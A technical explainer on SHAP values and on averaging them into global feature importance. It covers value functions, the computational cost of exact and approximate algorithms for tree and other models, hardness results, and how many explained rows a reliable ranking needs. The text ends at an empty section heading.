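# Averaging SHAP values into global feature importance: cost, lost signs and the choice of output scale

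## What is a SHAP value, and how does it become a global ranking?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a machine-learning model's predictions one at a time. For each row of data, it gives every input feature, such as age or income, a signed number called a SHAP value. A positive value means the feature pushed the prediction up from the model's average prediction, and a negative value means it pushed the prediction down. The values add up to exactly the difference between the prediction and the average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which spread quickly. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes it as now "by far the most widely used method for generating explanations" in science.

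Many users care more about which features matter to the model overall than about any single prediction. So they compute SHAP values for many rows and average the absolute values for each feature. They usually plot these averages as a bar chart, with the longest bar at the top, and read it as a ranking of how much each feature matters to the model.

### Shapley's formula

SHAP's arithmetic comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players who contributed to it unequally. The players join one at a time, and each changes the payoff by some amount on joining. That amount depends on who has already joined, so a player's share is the average over every possible order. In SHAP, the players are the features, the payoff is the model's output for one row, and a feature joins when its value becomes known.

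Write M for the number of features and S for a set of features whose values are known. Write v(S) for the output that one ascribes to the model on the strength of S alone. The rule v is the value function. The SHAP value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The difference on the right is the change that comes with learning i once S is known. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are 2 to the power M − 1 such sets, so nobody evaluates the formula literally for a model with many features.

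A toy model in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates the averaging. It puts a patient's risk at 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and at 0 otherwise. All four combinations are equally common, so the average risk is 20, and a patient with both symptoms is 60 points above it. If we learn about the fever first, the expected risk rises from 20 to 40, and learning about the cough then raises it to 80. That order credits 20 points to the fever and 40 to the cough. The reverse order swaps the credits, so each symptom averages 30. When Lundberg and colleagues showed the model to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points, the even split was the most popular answer. This is mild evidence that the rule matches common sense, but it is little help in judging the rule for models with hundreds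 of features, where people have no intuitions to compare it with.

The stronger argument is a proof by Lundberg and Lee that, among explanations that express a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only the Shapley rule meets three conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's output. A missing feature must get a contribution of zero. The third condition, consistency, requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are known, its credit must not fall. But the proof takes the value function as given, so it doesn't determine what the payoff of an incomplete set of features should be.

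### What it means not to know a feature

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so evaluating v(S) requires substitute values for the unknown features. There are two main proposals for choosing them.

Interventional SHAP holds the known features at their actual values, fills in the others from rows of data without regard to the known ones, and averages the model's outputs:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest)

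Observational SHAP fills them in from their distribution given the known ones:

v(S) = average of f(X), given that X_S = x_S

Suppose a model takes height and weight as inputs, and we know only that a person is two metres tall. The interventional rule will sometimes combine that height with the weight of a small child, while the observational rule uses only weights that occur among very tall people. The two rules coincide when features are independent of one another, but Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the Shapley values differ when features are dependent.

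The observational and interventional rules can give different answers about whether a feature matters at all. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a case with two binary features that always take the same value, each being 1 half the time. The model outputs the first feature. Under the observational rule, the second feature gets half the credit because knowing it reveals the first. In a row of ones, each feature therefore gets +0.25, whereas the interventional rule gives +0.5 to the first and 0 to the second. When absolute values are averaged over all rows, the two features tie at 0.25 under the observational rule, but score 0.5 and 0 under the interventional rule.

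Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional rule is the right one. They argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, however the real-world quantities behind those inputs affect one another, and that asking what one input does means asking what happens when somebody sets it by hand. The usual objection is that the interventional rule evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a two-metre toddler. The model wasn't trained on such combinations, so its outputs for them may be meaningless.

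Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and offer an experiment for each side. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and reset the features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking. This is a weak test, because in a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly the contribution that resetting it to its average removes. It does show that an applicant who wants to change the bank's prediction should ask for interventional SHAP values.

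The second experiment used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Chen and colleagues fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest, and ranked the genes by the average size of their SHAP values. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes because it spread credit to genes correlated with those the Lasso picked. An elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features, achieved much of the same improvement with interventional SHAP values. An analyst who wants to find causes in the data, rather than describe what the model relies on, can therefore account for correlation through the choice of model as well as the value function.

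The interventional rule now dominates both recent research and the most widely used software, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026). This came about partly by accident. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational rule, but they found its conditional averages hard to compute, so they approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to the interventional calculation.

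Tree models are a partial exception. According to its documentation, the SHAP library by default uses the interventional rule for these models if the user supplies background data, the rows that provide values for unknown features. Otherwise, it follows the branches of each tree and, at a split on an unknown feature, weights the two sides by how many training rows went each way. The same function run on the same model can therefore give different SHAP values with and without background data.

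Background data serve a different purpose from the explained rows, even when the two sets overlap or are identical. The background determines the average prediction against which SHAP values are measured, and the library's documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 random rows for it. The explained rows are the ones whose predictions the analyst breaks down into SHAP values and then averages over for the global ranking. There may be far more of them than background rows.

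### Two properties worth knowing

The first is efficiency, also known as local accuracy. For any row, the SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. In the toy medical model, 30 + 30 = 80 − 20.

The second is linearity. If one model is the sum of two others, its SHAP values are the sums of theirs, and multiplying a model's output by a constant multiplies every SHAP value by the same constant. Suppose we add 10 points of risk to the toy model's output whenever the patient has a cough. Half of all patients cough, so the extra term adds 5 to the SHAP value of cough for those who do and subtracts 5 for those who don't. For the patient with both symptoms, the value for cough rises from 30 to 35 and the value for fever stays at 30. The prediction is now 90 and the average is 25, and the two values sum to the difference, 65.

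Linearity covers only sums and multiples of model outputs, and it requires the background and value function to stay fixed. If a nonlinear function transforms the output, applying that function to the old SHAP values does not generally give the new ones.

For a linear model, interventional SHAP needs no averaging over orderings. A feature with weight w and value x has the SHAP value w(x − μ), where μ is the feature's average in the background data. The explanation starts from the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee's original statement of this result mistakenly starts from the model's intercept, which equals the average prediction only if the features' weighted averages sum to zero.

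### From one row to a ranking

Running SHAP on many rows produces a table of numbers with one line per row and one column per feature. The teaching slides in Interpretable Machine Learning's *Global SHAP* present the global score as a column average of this table with the signs removed:

Iⱼ = (1/n) Σ |φⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾|

This is mean absolute SHAP, where n is the number of explained rows and φⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the SHAP value of feature j in row i. The slides' example is a model of daily bicycle rentals. Temperature and year rank far above the other features, and public holidays rank last.

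The 2017 paper was about single predictions. The extension to whole datasets came with work on tree models, which combine many decision trees. Analysts had long summarised these models with cruder scores. One of them, gain, adds up the reduction in error from all the splits on a feature, and another counts the splits. Lundberg and colleagues showed in 2018 that both can rank features in the wrong order. In the toy model with the cough bonus, cough matters more than fever, yet both scores rank fever higher. Mean absolute SHAP gets the order right. It is 20 for each feature in the original model, and 25 for cough and 20 for fever once the bonus is added. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records how much the model's error grows, also gets the order right. Their 2018 paper also introduced a plot that sorts features by the sum of their absolute SHAP values, which gives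 the same order as the mean.

A preprint, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), and its journal version, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), then presented combining many local explanations into a global picture as one of their main contributions. Whitehouse and colleagues trace the recommendation to use mean absolute SHAP as a global measure to this work. The work also provided algorithms fast enough to explain whole datasets, and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) says these algorithms played a major part in the SHAP library's popularity.

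The function documented in SHAP's *bar plot* page needs only a table of SHAP values to rank features by mean absolute value, and it shows ten bars by default. The R package treeshap computes the same quantity for its *SHAP value based Feature Importance plot*. Whitehouse and colleagues say mean absolute SHAP and mean squared SHAP are the two most common ways to turn local explanations into global ones, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten scientific papers from 2022 to 2024 as examples of SHAP being used globally. Researchers also use the scores to select features, keeping those at the top and discarding those at the bottom.

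Mean absolute SHAP measures how far a feature moves the model's output on average, in the units of that output. The formula doesn't use the true outcomes, so a feature that strongly affects the predictions ranks highly even if it doesn't make them more accurate. That ranking is correct, because the score describes the model's behavior rather than its accuracy. Permutation importance depends on the model's errors, so it can rank the same feature near the bottom.

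### Log odds, the logistic function and calibration

For a classifier, "the units of that output" can be those of a raw score or a probability. Many classifiers compute a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative, and then convert it to a probability. In logistic regression and most gradient-boosted models (which add up the outputs of many small trees), the raw score is in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to log odds of 0, about 2.2 and about 4.6.

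The logistic function goes the other way and turns a raw score z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The curve that converts log odds to probability is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Raising the log-odds score from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Raising the score from 5 to 6, an equal step in log odds, raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998.

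Users who accept the SHAP library's defaults may not notice which output scale they are using, because the bar charts look alike. By default, SHAP values are in log odds for a binary classifier built with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting library, and in probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest, which averages the votes of many trees.

A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a share p turn out positive. For example, of 1,000 borrowers with a predicted default risk of 0.2, about 200 should default. A model can rank borrowers perfectly by risk and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it predicts 0.9 for a group of whom 60% default. Analysts often correct this after training with a function that adjusts the scores. Temperature scaling, one of the simplest corrections, divides every raw score by a single fitted number, T.

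### A ranking worked by hand

A model with two independent features, each either 0 or 1, shows how the global score behaves. Feature A is 1 in half of all rows, and feature B is 1 in 5% of them. The model's raw score, in log odds, is A + 10B.

The average of A is 0.5 and the average of 10B is also 0.5, so the average score is 1. The model is linear, so the SHAP value of A is A − 0.5 and that of B is 10(B − 0.05). The features are independent, so the interventional and observational rules agree. Only four kinds of row exist:

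| A | B | Share of rows | Score | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 47.5% | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 10 | −0.5 | +9.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 11 | +0.5 | +9.5 |

Efficiency holds in each line. In the last one, for example, 0.5 + 9.5 = 11 − 1.

The size of A's SHAP value is 0.5 in every row, so its mean absolute SHAP is 0.50. B's is 0.05 × 9.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.95, nearly twice as large, so B ranks first. Mean squared SHAP would also rank B first, but by a much wider margin, 4.75 against 0.25, because squaring gives more weight to B's rare large values.

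Half of B's total comes from the 95% of rows where B is 0. Each of those rows gets −0.5 because the background contains some rows where B is 1, which raises the average that every prediction is measured against. If the analyst used the same model and explained the same rows, but drew the background only from rows where B is 0, B's SHAP value would be 10 in the rare rows and 0 in all the others. Its mean absolute SHAP would then be 0.50, equal to A's.

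The result "B first, 0.95 to 0.50" leaves three questions open. The first is how much computation the average takes for a real model, which may have hundreds of features and millions of rows. Here the calculation took one line per feature. The second is what happened to the signs. B's SHAP value is strongly positive in a few rows and slightly negative in the rest, but its score would still be 0.95 if every sign were reversed. The third is whether log odds were the right output to explain. B ranks first because of a jump of 10 in log odds, but a probability that starts at one half can rise by at most another half.

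## How much does it cost to explain every row?

For the linear model A + 10B, each SHAP value took one subtraction and one multiplication. Most models have no such shortcut. If the analyst can only feed rows in and read predictions out, finding v(S) means running the model, and the number of runs is a product of three factors:

model evaluations = explained rows × feature subsets × background rows

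Every explained row needs its own SHAP values. Under the interventional rule, computing v(S) for a single subset requires running the model once for each background row. Turning the finished SHAP values into a global score takes almost no computation.

Explaining a row takes a lot of computation mainly because there are so many subsets of features. Each feature is either known or unknown, so M features have 2^M subsets. Shapley's formula for one feature pairs each subset that lacks the feature with the same subset plus the feature, so it uses every subset once. The calculations for the other features reuse the same values of v(S), so the total stays at 2^M. That is 1,024 subsets for 10 features, about a million for 20 and about 1.07 billion for 30.

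With 30 features, 10,000 explained rows and 100 background rows, exact computation would take about 10¹⁵ model evaluations. A model that makes a million predictions per second would need 34 years.

### KernelSHAP: a regression on sampled subsets

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, works for any model. It evaluates v(S) for only a sample of subsets and estimates the SHAP values by regression.

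Each sampled subset becomes one line of a small dataset. The inputs are M zeros and ones that record which features are known, and the target is v(S). KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear regression to these lines, and the coefficient of each feature is its estimated SHAP value. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are exactly the SHAP values if the regression includes every subset and gives each one the weight

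(M − 1) / ( C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) )

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set. KernelSHAP therefore forces the fitted line to equal the average prediction when no features are known and the actual prediction when all are, so the estimates satisfy efficiency even with a small sample.

A small sample can work because a few subsets carry a large share of the weight. With 30 features, the 30 subsets with one known feature together carry nearly eight times as much weight as the roughly 155 million subsets with 15. The 60 subsets in which exactly one feature is known, or exactly one is unknown, carry about a quarter of the total.

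According to the KernelExplainer page of the SHAP documentation, the default number of samples is 2M + 2,048, and Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a documentation page from a software company, confirms that this setting counts subsets. For 30 features it comes to 2,108, so the example now costs

10,000 × 2,108 × 100 = 2,108,000,000

or about 2.1 billion model evaluations. At a million predictions per second that is 35 minutes. At a thousand per second, it is 24 days.

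Sampling reduces computation but introduces error. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *QuadraSHAP* that the usual guarantees for standard sampling methods require a number of subsets that grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many subsets.

A default setting in the SHAP library's KernelSHAP can distort a global ranking. Since version 0.47.0, it selects ten features for each row and gives the others a SHAP value of zero. This makes a single explanation easier to read, but in the example it sets 20 of the 30 features to zero in every row. A feature that always came eleventh would get a mean absolute SHAP of zero, the same as a feature the model ignores. Analysts who want a global ranking can avoid this by setting the l1_reg option to 0 or False, according to Seldon's page.

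The background is the easiest factor to cut. For larger problems, the KernelExplainer page recommends a single reference row or a summary of the data by k-means, which replaces many rows with a few cluster centres. One reference row would reduce the count in the example to 21 million, but it could change the ranking, as a different background did in the A + 10B model. By default, the R package *kernelshap* uses 200 background rows, computes exact values for up to 8 features (256 subsets), and combines exact calculation with sampling for more than 8.

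### TreeSHAP: reading the tree instead of running it

A decision tree is a list of explicit rules, so an algorithm can work out v(S) from the tree's structure. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed for tree models, uses this idea.

SHAP values are linear in the model, so TreeSHAP can explain each tree separately and add up the results. The same property lets it split each tree into its leaves and treat each leaf as a small model that outputs the leaf's value if a row lands there and zero otherwise. Only the features on the path from the root to the leaf can affect this small model, so in a tree of depth D it depends on at most D features, however many the dataset has.

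Path-dependent TreeSHAP, which needs no background data, computes v(S) for a leaf by multiplying the leaf's value by the share of training rows that reached it, then by one factor for each known feature on the path. The factor is zero if the explained row fails any split on that feature. Otherwise, it is 1 divided by the share of training rows that passed all the splits on that feature.

For example, suppose the tree in the fever and cough model splits on fever first and then on cough. The leaf for patients with both symptoms has the value 80, and a quarter of patients reach it, so v is 20 when neither symptom is known. Half of the patients at each split continue toward this leaf, so each known symptom doubles v, to 40 when one is known and 80 when both are. These are the same values as before, so each symptom again gets 30.

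Multiplication is what makes the exponential sum avoidable. The weights in Shapley's formula depend only on the size of S, so TreeSHAP doesn't need the products for individual subsets. It needs only their total for each size, and there are at most D + 1 sizes. At each leaf, the algorithm removes each of the D features in turn from these totals, and each removal takes about D steps. The cost for one explained row is therefore proportional to

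T × L × D²

for T trees with L leaves each.

With 100 trees of 64 leaves and depth 6, the default depth in XGBoost, this comes to 230,400 steps per row. In the example above, KernelSHAP would run the same model 210,800 times per row, passing about 600 splits each time, for a total of about 126 million steps. The ratio of about 550 is only a rough guide, because the steps don't all take the same amount of computation. TreeSHAP also gives exact values, while KernelSHAP gives estimates.

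### Faster algorithms and the trouble with deep trees

The D² term adds little computation at depth 6 but a lot at depth 16 or 30. Linear TreeSHAP, published in 2022, reduced the computation per row to T × L × D. It represents the totals for each leaf as the coefficients of a polynomial. An algebraic identity lets it add the polynomials of many leaves and extract SHAP values from the sum, whereas TreeSHAP has to extract them leaf by leaf.

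This is a clear improvement in theory, but the extraction requires inverting a matrix, which Li, Yu and Low (2026) show in *TreeGrad-Ranker* can greatly magnify rounding errors. The matrix's condition number, which measures how much it can inflate a small relative error, grows exponentially with depth and exceeds 100,000 at depth 20. In their experiments, Linear TreeSHAP's numerical error was up to 10¹⁵ times larger than that of TreeGrad-Shap, their own stable algorithm with the same theoretical speed.

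The original TreeSHAP remains stable in deeper trees, but it eventually fails too. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) trained trees of increasing depth on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing with 784 pixels as features. At each depth, they measured how far the sum of the SHAP values was from the total that efficiency requires. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32 because it subtracts large numbers that are nearly equal, which leaves mostly rounding error.

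An XGBoost model with default settings has much shallower trees than this, but a random forest with no depth limit may reach these depths. The SHAP library's tree explainer checks by default that the SHAP values add up to the raw score, so this kind of failure should raise an error. Users sometimes switch the check off to silence the error, which is a mistake for very deep trees.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which Wettenstein and colleagues released in May 2026, addresses both speed and stability. It replaces the sum over subset sizes with an average over probabilities. If each of the other features is known independently with probability p, learning feature i changes the prediction by some average amount. Averaging that amount over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives exactly the SHAP value.

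For fever in the toy model, the starting value is 20 and the factor for fever is 2. The factor for cough is 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise, so on average it is 1 + p. The SHAP value is

20 × (2 − 1) × (average of 1 + p for p from 0 to 1) = 20 × 1.5 = 30

The expression inside the average is a polynomial in p, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature can average it exactly by evaluating it at a few well-chosen points. One point, p = 0.5, is enough for the toy model, and a path with 30 different features needs 15. TreeGrad-Shap computes SHAP values this way. Wettenstein and colleagues found that 8 points were enough to reduce the error to the limit of single-precision arithmetic, even for the deepest trees they tried. With the number of points fixed, the computation per row is in practice proportional to T × L, with no depth term. Every factor is positive, so large numbers never cancel.

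The tests covered 12 XGBoost models trained on four datasets, with 1,000 rows explained each time. On an Intel Xeon E5-2698 v4 processor, the new method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. The smallest gain was for a shallow model of California house prices, which both methods explained in about three milliseconds. A Fashion-MNIST model with 10,000 trees of depth up to 16 took 51.8 seconds with TreeSHAP and 5.6 with the new method. At those rates, a million rows would take about 14 hours with TreeSHAP and an hour and a half with the new method. On an Nvidia V100 graphics card, the new method was between 1.84 and 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeSHAP, the earlier algorithm for graphics cards.

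Many users will get this speedup without doing anything. XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version of the code for the release after 3.2.0, and the SHAP library passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost. The tree explainer also has an older "approximate" option, which considers only one ordering of the features. According to the SHAP documentation, this option gives too much weight to the lower splits of a tree and loses the consistency guarantee. With exact values this fast to compute, there is little reason to use it.

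### What background data add to the bill

All the tree timings so far are for path-dependent SHAP, the fastest variant. But it relies on training-row counts that depend on how the tree is arranged, so two trees that make identical predictions can get different SHAP values.

In the medical model, suppose half of patients have a fever, half have a cough and 40% have both. The risk is still 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for the rest, so the average risk is now 32. For a patient with both symptoms, fever gets 36 points and cough gets 12 if the tree splits on fever first. A tree that splits on cough first makes exactly the same predictions, but fever gets 12 and cough gets 36. Interventional SHAP gives each symptom 24 in both cases.

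This is a good reason to use background data despite the extra computation. Another is that the SHAP library can convert a tree model's raw score to a probability before explaining it only under the interventional rule, which needs background data.

The original interventional algorithm compares every explained row with every background row, so its running time grows with the product of the two row counts. The running time of PLTreeShap, published in 2023, grows with their sum instead. Nadel and Wettenstein reduced the running time further with the WOODELF algorithm in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025).

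WOODELF turns each leaf into a statement in Boolean logic. For one explained row and one background row, each split on the way to the leaf determines a condition. If only the explained row passes the split, the prediction can reach the leaf only when the feature is known, and if only the background row passes, only when the feature is unknown. If both pass, the split imposes no condition, and if neither does, the prediction cannot reach the leaf. In one example from the paper, a prediction reaches a leaf with value 4 exactly when age is known and blood sugar is not. A short formula converts this condition into SHAP values of +2 for age and −2 for blood sugar.

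The condition depends on the background row only through which splits the row passes and fails. A path with six splits has 64 possible patterns of passes and failures. WOODELF counts how many background rows have each pattern, builds a table of contributions for each leaf, and then looks up each explained row in the table. Using five million background rows therefore takes little more work than using five thousand.

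Nadel and Wettenstein tested WOODELF on the KDD Cup 1999 network-intrusion data, with an XGBoost model of 100 trees of depth 6. They explained about 3 million rows with 127 features, using 4.9 million background rows for the interventional version. They ran the tests on Google Colab, with an Nvidia A100 for WOODELF's graphics-card results. The table gives the running times, with their estimates marked "est.".

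| Method | Path-dependent | With background data |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP library, processor | 51 minutes | 8 years (est.) |
| Best earlier processor method | 373 seconds | 44 minutes |
| GPUTreeSHAP, graphics card | 7.9 seconds | 3 months (est.) |
| WOODELF, processor | 96 seconds | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF, graphics card | 3.3 seconds | 16 seconds |

The fall from 8 years to 16 seconds starts from an artificial baseline, because nobody would have run the old algorithm with 4.9 million background rows. With 100 rows, it would have taken roughly an hour and a half, since its running time is proportional to the number of background rows. Nadel and Wettenstein found that the SHAP library used only the first 100 rows of any larger background, although its documentation recommends up to 1,000. In practice, analysts no longer need to choose a small background sample to save time.

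WOODELF also slows down on deep trees, because building its tables takes time proportional to 3^D for trees of depth D. This factor is 729 at depth 6 and about 43 million at depth 16. Nadel and Wettenstein acknowledge that PLTreeShap or the SHAP library may be faster for very deep trees or small datasets.

### Models whose output is a product

Averaging over p works for any model whose output is a product of one factor per feature, or a sum of such products. QuadraSHAP, also from May 2026, applies it to this broader family, which includes tree ensembles and some kernel methods. For a given number of evaluation points, the computation needed to explain each row is proportional to the number of products times the number of features times the number of background rows.

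Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on a Cox model, a standard model in survival analysis that multiplies a patient's baseline risk by a factor for each feature. They trained the model on brain-tumour patients with 396,065 DNA methylation measurements each, and explained its predictions for five patients against a background of 30. Exact computation took 311 seconds per patient on an Nvidia RTX 5090. When they allowed an error of one millionth, the algorithm selected about 50 evaluation points instead of 198,033 and took 0.36 seconds per patient. At these speeds, explaining 10,000 patients would take 36 days with exact computation and an hour with the approximation.

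This result also shows how much the amount of computation depends on which output one explains. The logarithm of the relative risk in a Cox model is a weighted sum, so its SHAP values come straight from the formula w(x − μ). Only the relative risk itself needs the more demanding calculation. The outputs of logistic regression differ even more. Its log odds are a weighted sum and take almost no computation to explain. Its odds, p/(1 − p), are a product that QuadraSHAP can handle. But Mohammadi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that computing exact SHAP values for its probabilities is #P-hard in general, even with independent features.

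### Where exact computation is provably hard

A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle, and NP-hard if it is at least as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. For both kinds of problem, the running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can avoid this.

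*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows which versions of SHAP are hard to compute for which models. Interventional SHAP takes polynomial time for linear regression, single decision trees and tree ensembles that sum their trees' outputs. Observational SHAP is NP-hard even for a single decision tree when the feature distribution comes from a table of data. There is therefore a sound computational reason for the interventional rule's popularity, apart from any philosophical case for it.

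SHAP values become hard to compute for tree ensembles when the trees vote and the output is the winning class. To prove this, we can turn a logical puzzle with m clauses into such an ensemble. Each clause gets a tree that votes yes if the clause holds and an extra switch feature is on, and another m − 1 trees always vote no. A yes majority then requires all m clauses to hold, so the switch has a positive SHAP value exactly if the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to compute that SHAP value would therefore be a fast way to solve the puzzle. The proof works even with a single background row.

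The result doesn't conflict with TreeSHAP's speed, because TreeSHAP explains the sum of the trees' scores, not the predicted class. For an XGBoost classifier, it is better to explain the raw score or probability, which are also more informative than a yes or no.

For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing exact SHAP values is intractable even in very simple settings, including with one background row. A later paper, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025), examines what makes the computation hard for binarized networks, whose weights and activations can only be +1 or −1. It remains hard when the number of layers is fixed, but takes polynomial time when the width of the layers is fixed. The paper also shows that, with enough processors working in parallel, the time for linear models and tree ensembles grows only with a power of the logarithm of the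 problem's size.

The word "global" in the first of these papers needs care. Marzouk and colleagues prove that global interventional SHAP takes polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and summed tree ensembles. But they define global SHAP as the expected value of the SHAP value over the data distribution, with its sign:

Φᵢ = E[φᵢ(x)]

This is the signed mean, not mean absolute SHAP, and the analysis explicitly excludes other global measures. In the A + 10B model, for example, the signed mean is zero for both features, but mean absolute SHAP is not.

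For a finite table, the distinction doesn't affect tractability, because if explaining one row takes polynomial time, so does explaining every row and averaging the absolute values. The distinction matters when the distribution is a formula that covers more possible inputs than anyone could list. Their method avoids listing the inputs by rearranging sums, but an absolute value inside the sum blocks that rearrangement, so their theorem doesn't provide a way to compute mean absolute SHAP without listing them.

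### Which models are still expensive in 2026?

SHAP values for linear models on their natural scale have always been fast to compute. They are now fast for gradient-boosted trees of ordinary depth too, and an analyst can explain millions of rows in minutes, with or without a large background dataset. Advice to explain only a small sample of rows because SHAP is slow is out of date for these models.

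Very large ensembles of deep trees are in between. Path-dependent SHAP may take hours for a million rows, but recent algorithms make it numerically reliable. Interventional SHAP is harder, because the methods that handle large backgrounds most efficiently scale exponentially with tree depth. The best option may be the older algorithm with a background of around 100 rows.

Computing time remains a serious obstacle for neural networks, for pipelines that combine several kinds of model, and for any model available only through a remote service. The hardness results rule out a fast, exact method that works for all neural networks, but not good approximations. KernelSHAP's running time depends heavily on the time per prediction. A small network that processes a million rows per second can complete the example's 2.1 billion evaluations in about 35 minutes. A large model that takes a tenth of a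 second per row would need almost seven years to run them one at a time.

When a model is slow to explain, some analysts train a tree model to imitate it and apply TreeSHAP to the imitation, a practice that Wettenstein and colleagues describe. The SHAP values are exact for the imitation, but they describe the original model only as well as the imitation matches it. Analysts can also explain fewer rows or use a method such as SAGE, which estimates global importance without explaining rows one by one.

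## How many rows are needed, and can explaining them one by one be avoided?

Explaining fewer rows takes proportionally less time, but it makes the ranking an estimate. Another random sample of rows would give slightly different averages, and features with similar scores could swap places. Even a ranking based on every row in a dataset is an estimate if it is meant to hold for future cases.

If the SHAP values are exact and the background is fixed, mean absolute SHAP is an ordinary sample average, so its standard error is

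standard error = SD(|φⱼ|) / √n

where SD(|φⱼ|) is the standard deviation of feature j's absolute SHAP values across rows and n is the number of explained rows. In the A + 10B model, the absolute SHAP value of B is 9.5 in 5% of rows and 0.5 in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 1.96. With 100 explained rows, B's score of 0.95 has a standard error of 0.196, about a fifth of the score. A's score has no sampling error, because its SHAP value has the same size in every row.

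### When is a gap between two features real?

To compare two features, we should subtract their absolute SHAP values within each row, which gives dᵢ = |φⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾| − |φₖ⁽ⁱ⁾|. The standard error of the difference between their mean absolute SHAP values is SD(d)/√n. Separate error bars on a bar chart are a poor substitute because both scores come from the same rows. If two features tend to have large SHAP values in the same rows, much of the sampling error cancels in the difference.

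Suppose the true scores of two features are 0.30 and 0.28, and the row-by-row differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.20. The table gives the approximate chance that a random sample of rows puts the two features in the wrong order.

| Explained rows | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.7 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 16% |
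| 400 | 0.010 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 3.2 | under 0.1% |

With 100 rows, nobody could say with any confidence which of these features ranks higher. For a gap of two standard errors, the analyst needs

n = (2 × SD(d) / gap)²

so halving the gap quadruples the number of rows. There is no single right sample size for a whole ranking. A few hundred rows may settle the top three places and leave the order of the tenth and eleventh features open.

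Rankings from small samples also vary on real data. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, trained an XGBoost model on bike-rental data and explained 1,000 samples of 50 rows each. One ranking came up in 69.4% of the samples and another in 29.1%. The two differed in whether the month or the working-day indicator mattered more.

They address this by reporting a range of possible ranks for each feature. For every pair of features, they run a paired t-test in each direction on the differences d. Ten features require 90 tests, so some would come out significant by luck. To guard against this, they use Holm's procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests. At the 5% level, the clearest of the 90 differences then has to exceed about 3.3 standard errors, instead of about 1.6 for a single test. They get each feature's possible ranks by counting how many others score significantly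 higher or lower. If three of the ten features score significantly higher than a given feature and five score significantly lower, its rank is fourth or fifth.

In most of the simulations, these ranges covered all the true ranks almost 100% of the time. The target was 90%, so the ranges are wider than they need to be. The tests took about a tenth as long as TreeSHAP took to compute the SHAP values, so adding the ranges to a bar chart takes little extra time.

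The t-test can fail when a feature has rare but very large SHAP values, as in the A + 10B model, and Neuhof and Benjamini warn that their guarantee may not hold in such cases. The gap between B and A averages 0.45 and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.96, so the formula gives a sample size of 76 rows. But a sample of 76 rows has a 2% chance of containing no row where B is 1, and a sample of 20 has a 36% chance. In those samples both features score exactly 0.50 and the estimated standard error is zero, so the analyst has no sign of the problem. If B were 1 in only one row in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 would still have a 37% chance of missing it. For a model with rare, strong features, it is safer to explain all the rows, or to oversample the rare cases and give them less weight in the average.

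### Errors that more explained rows don't fix

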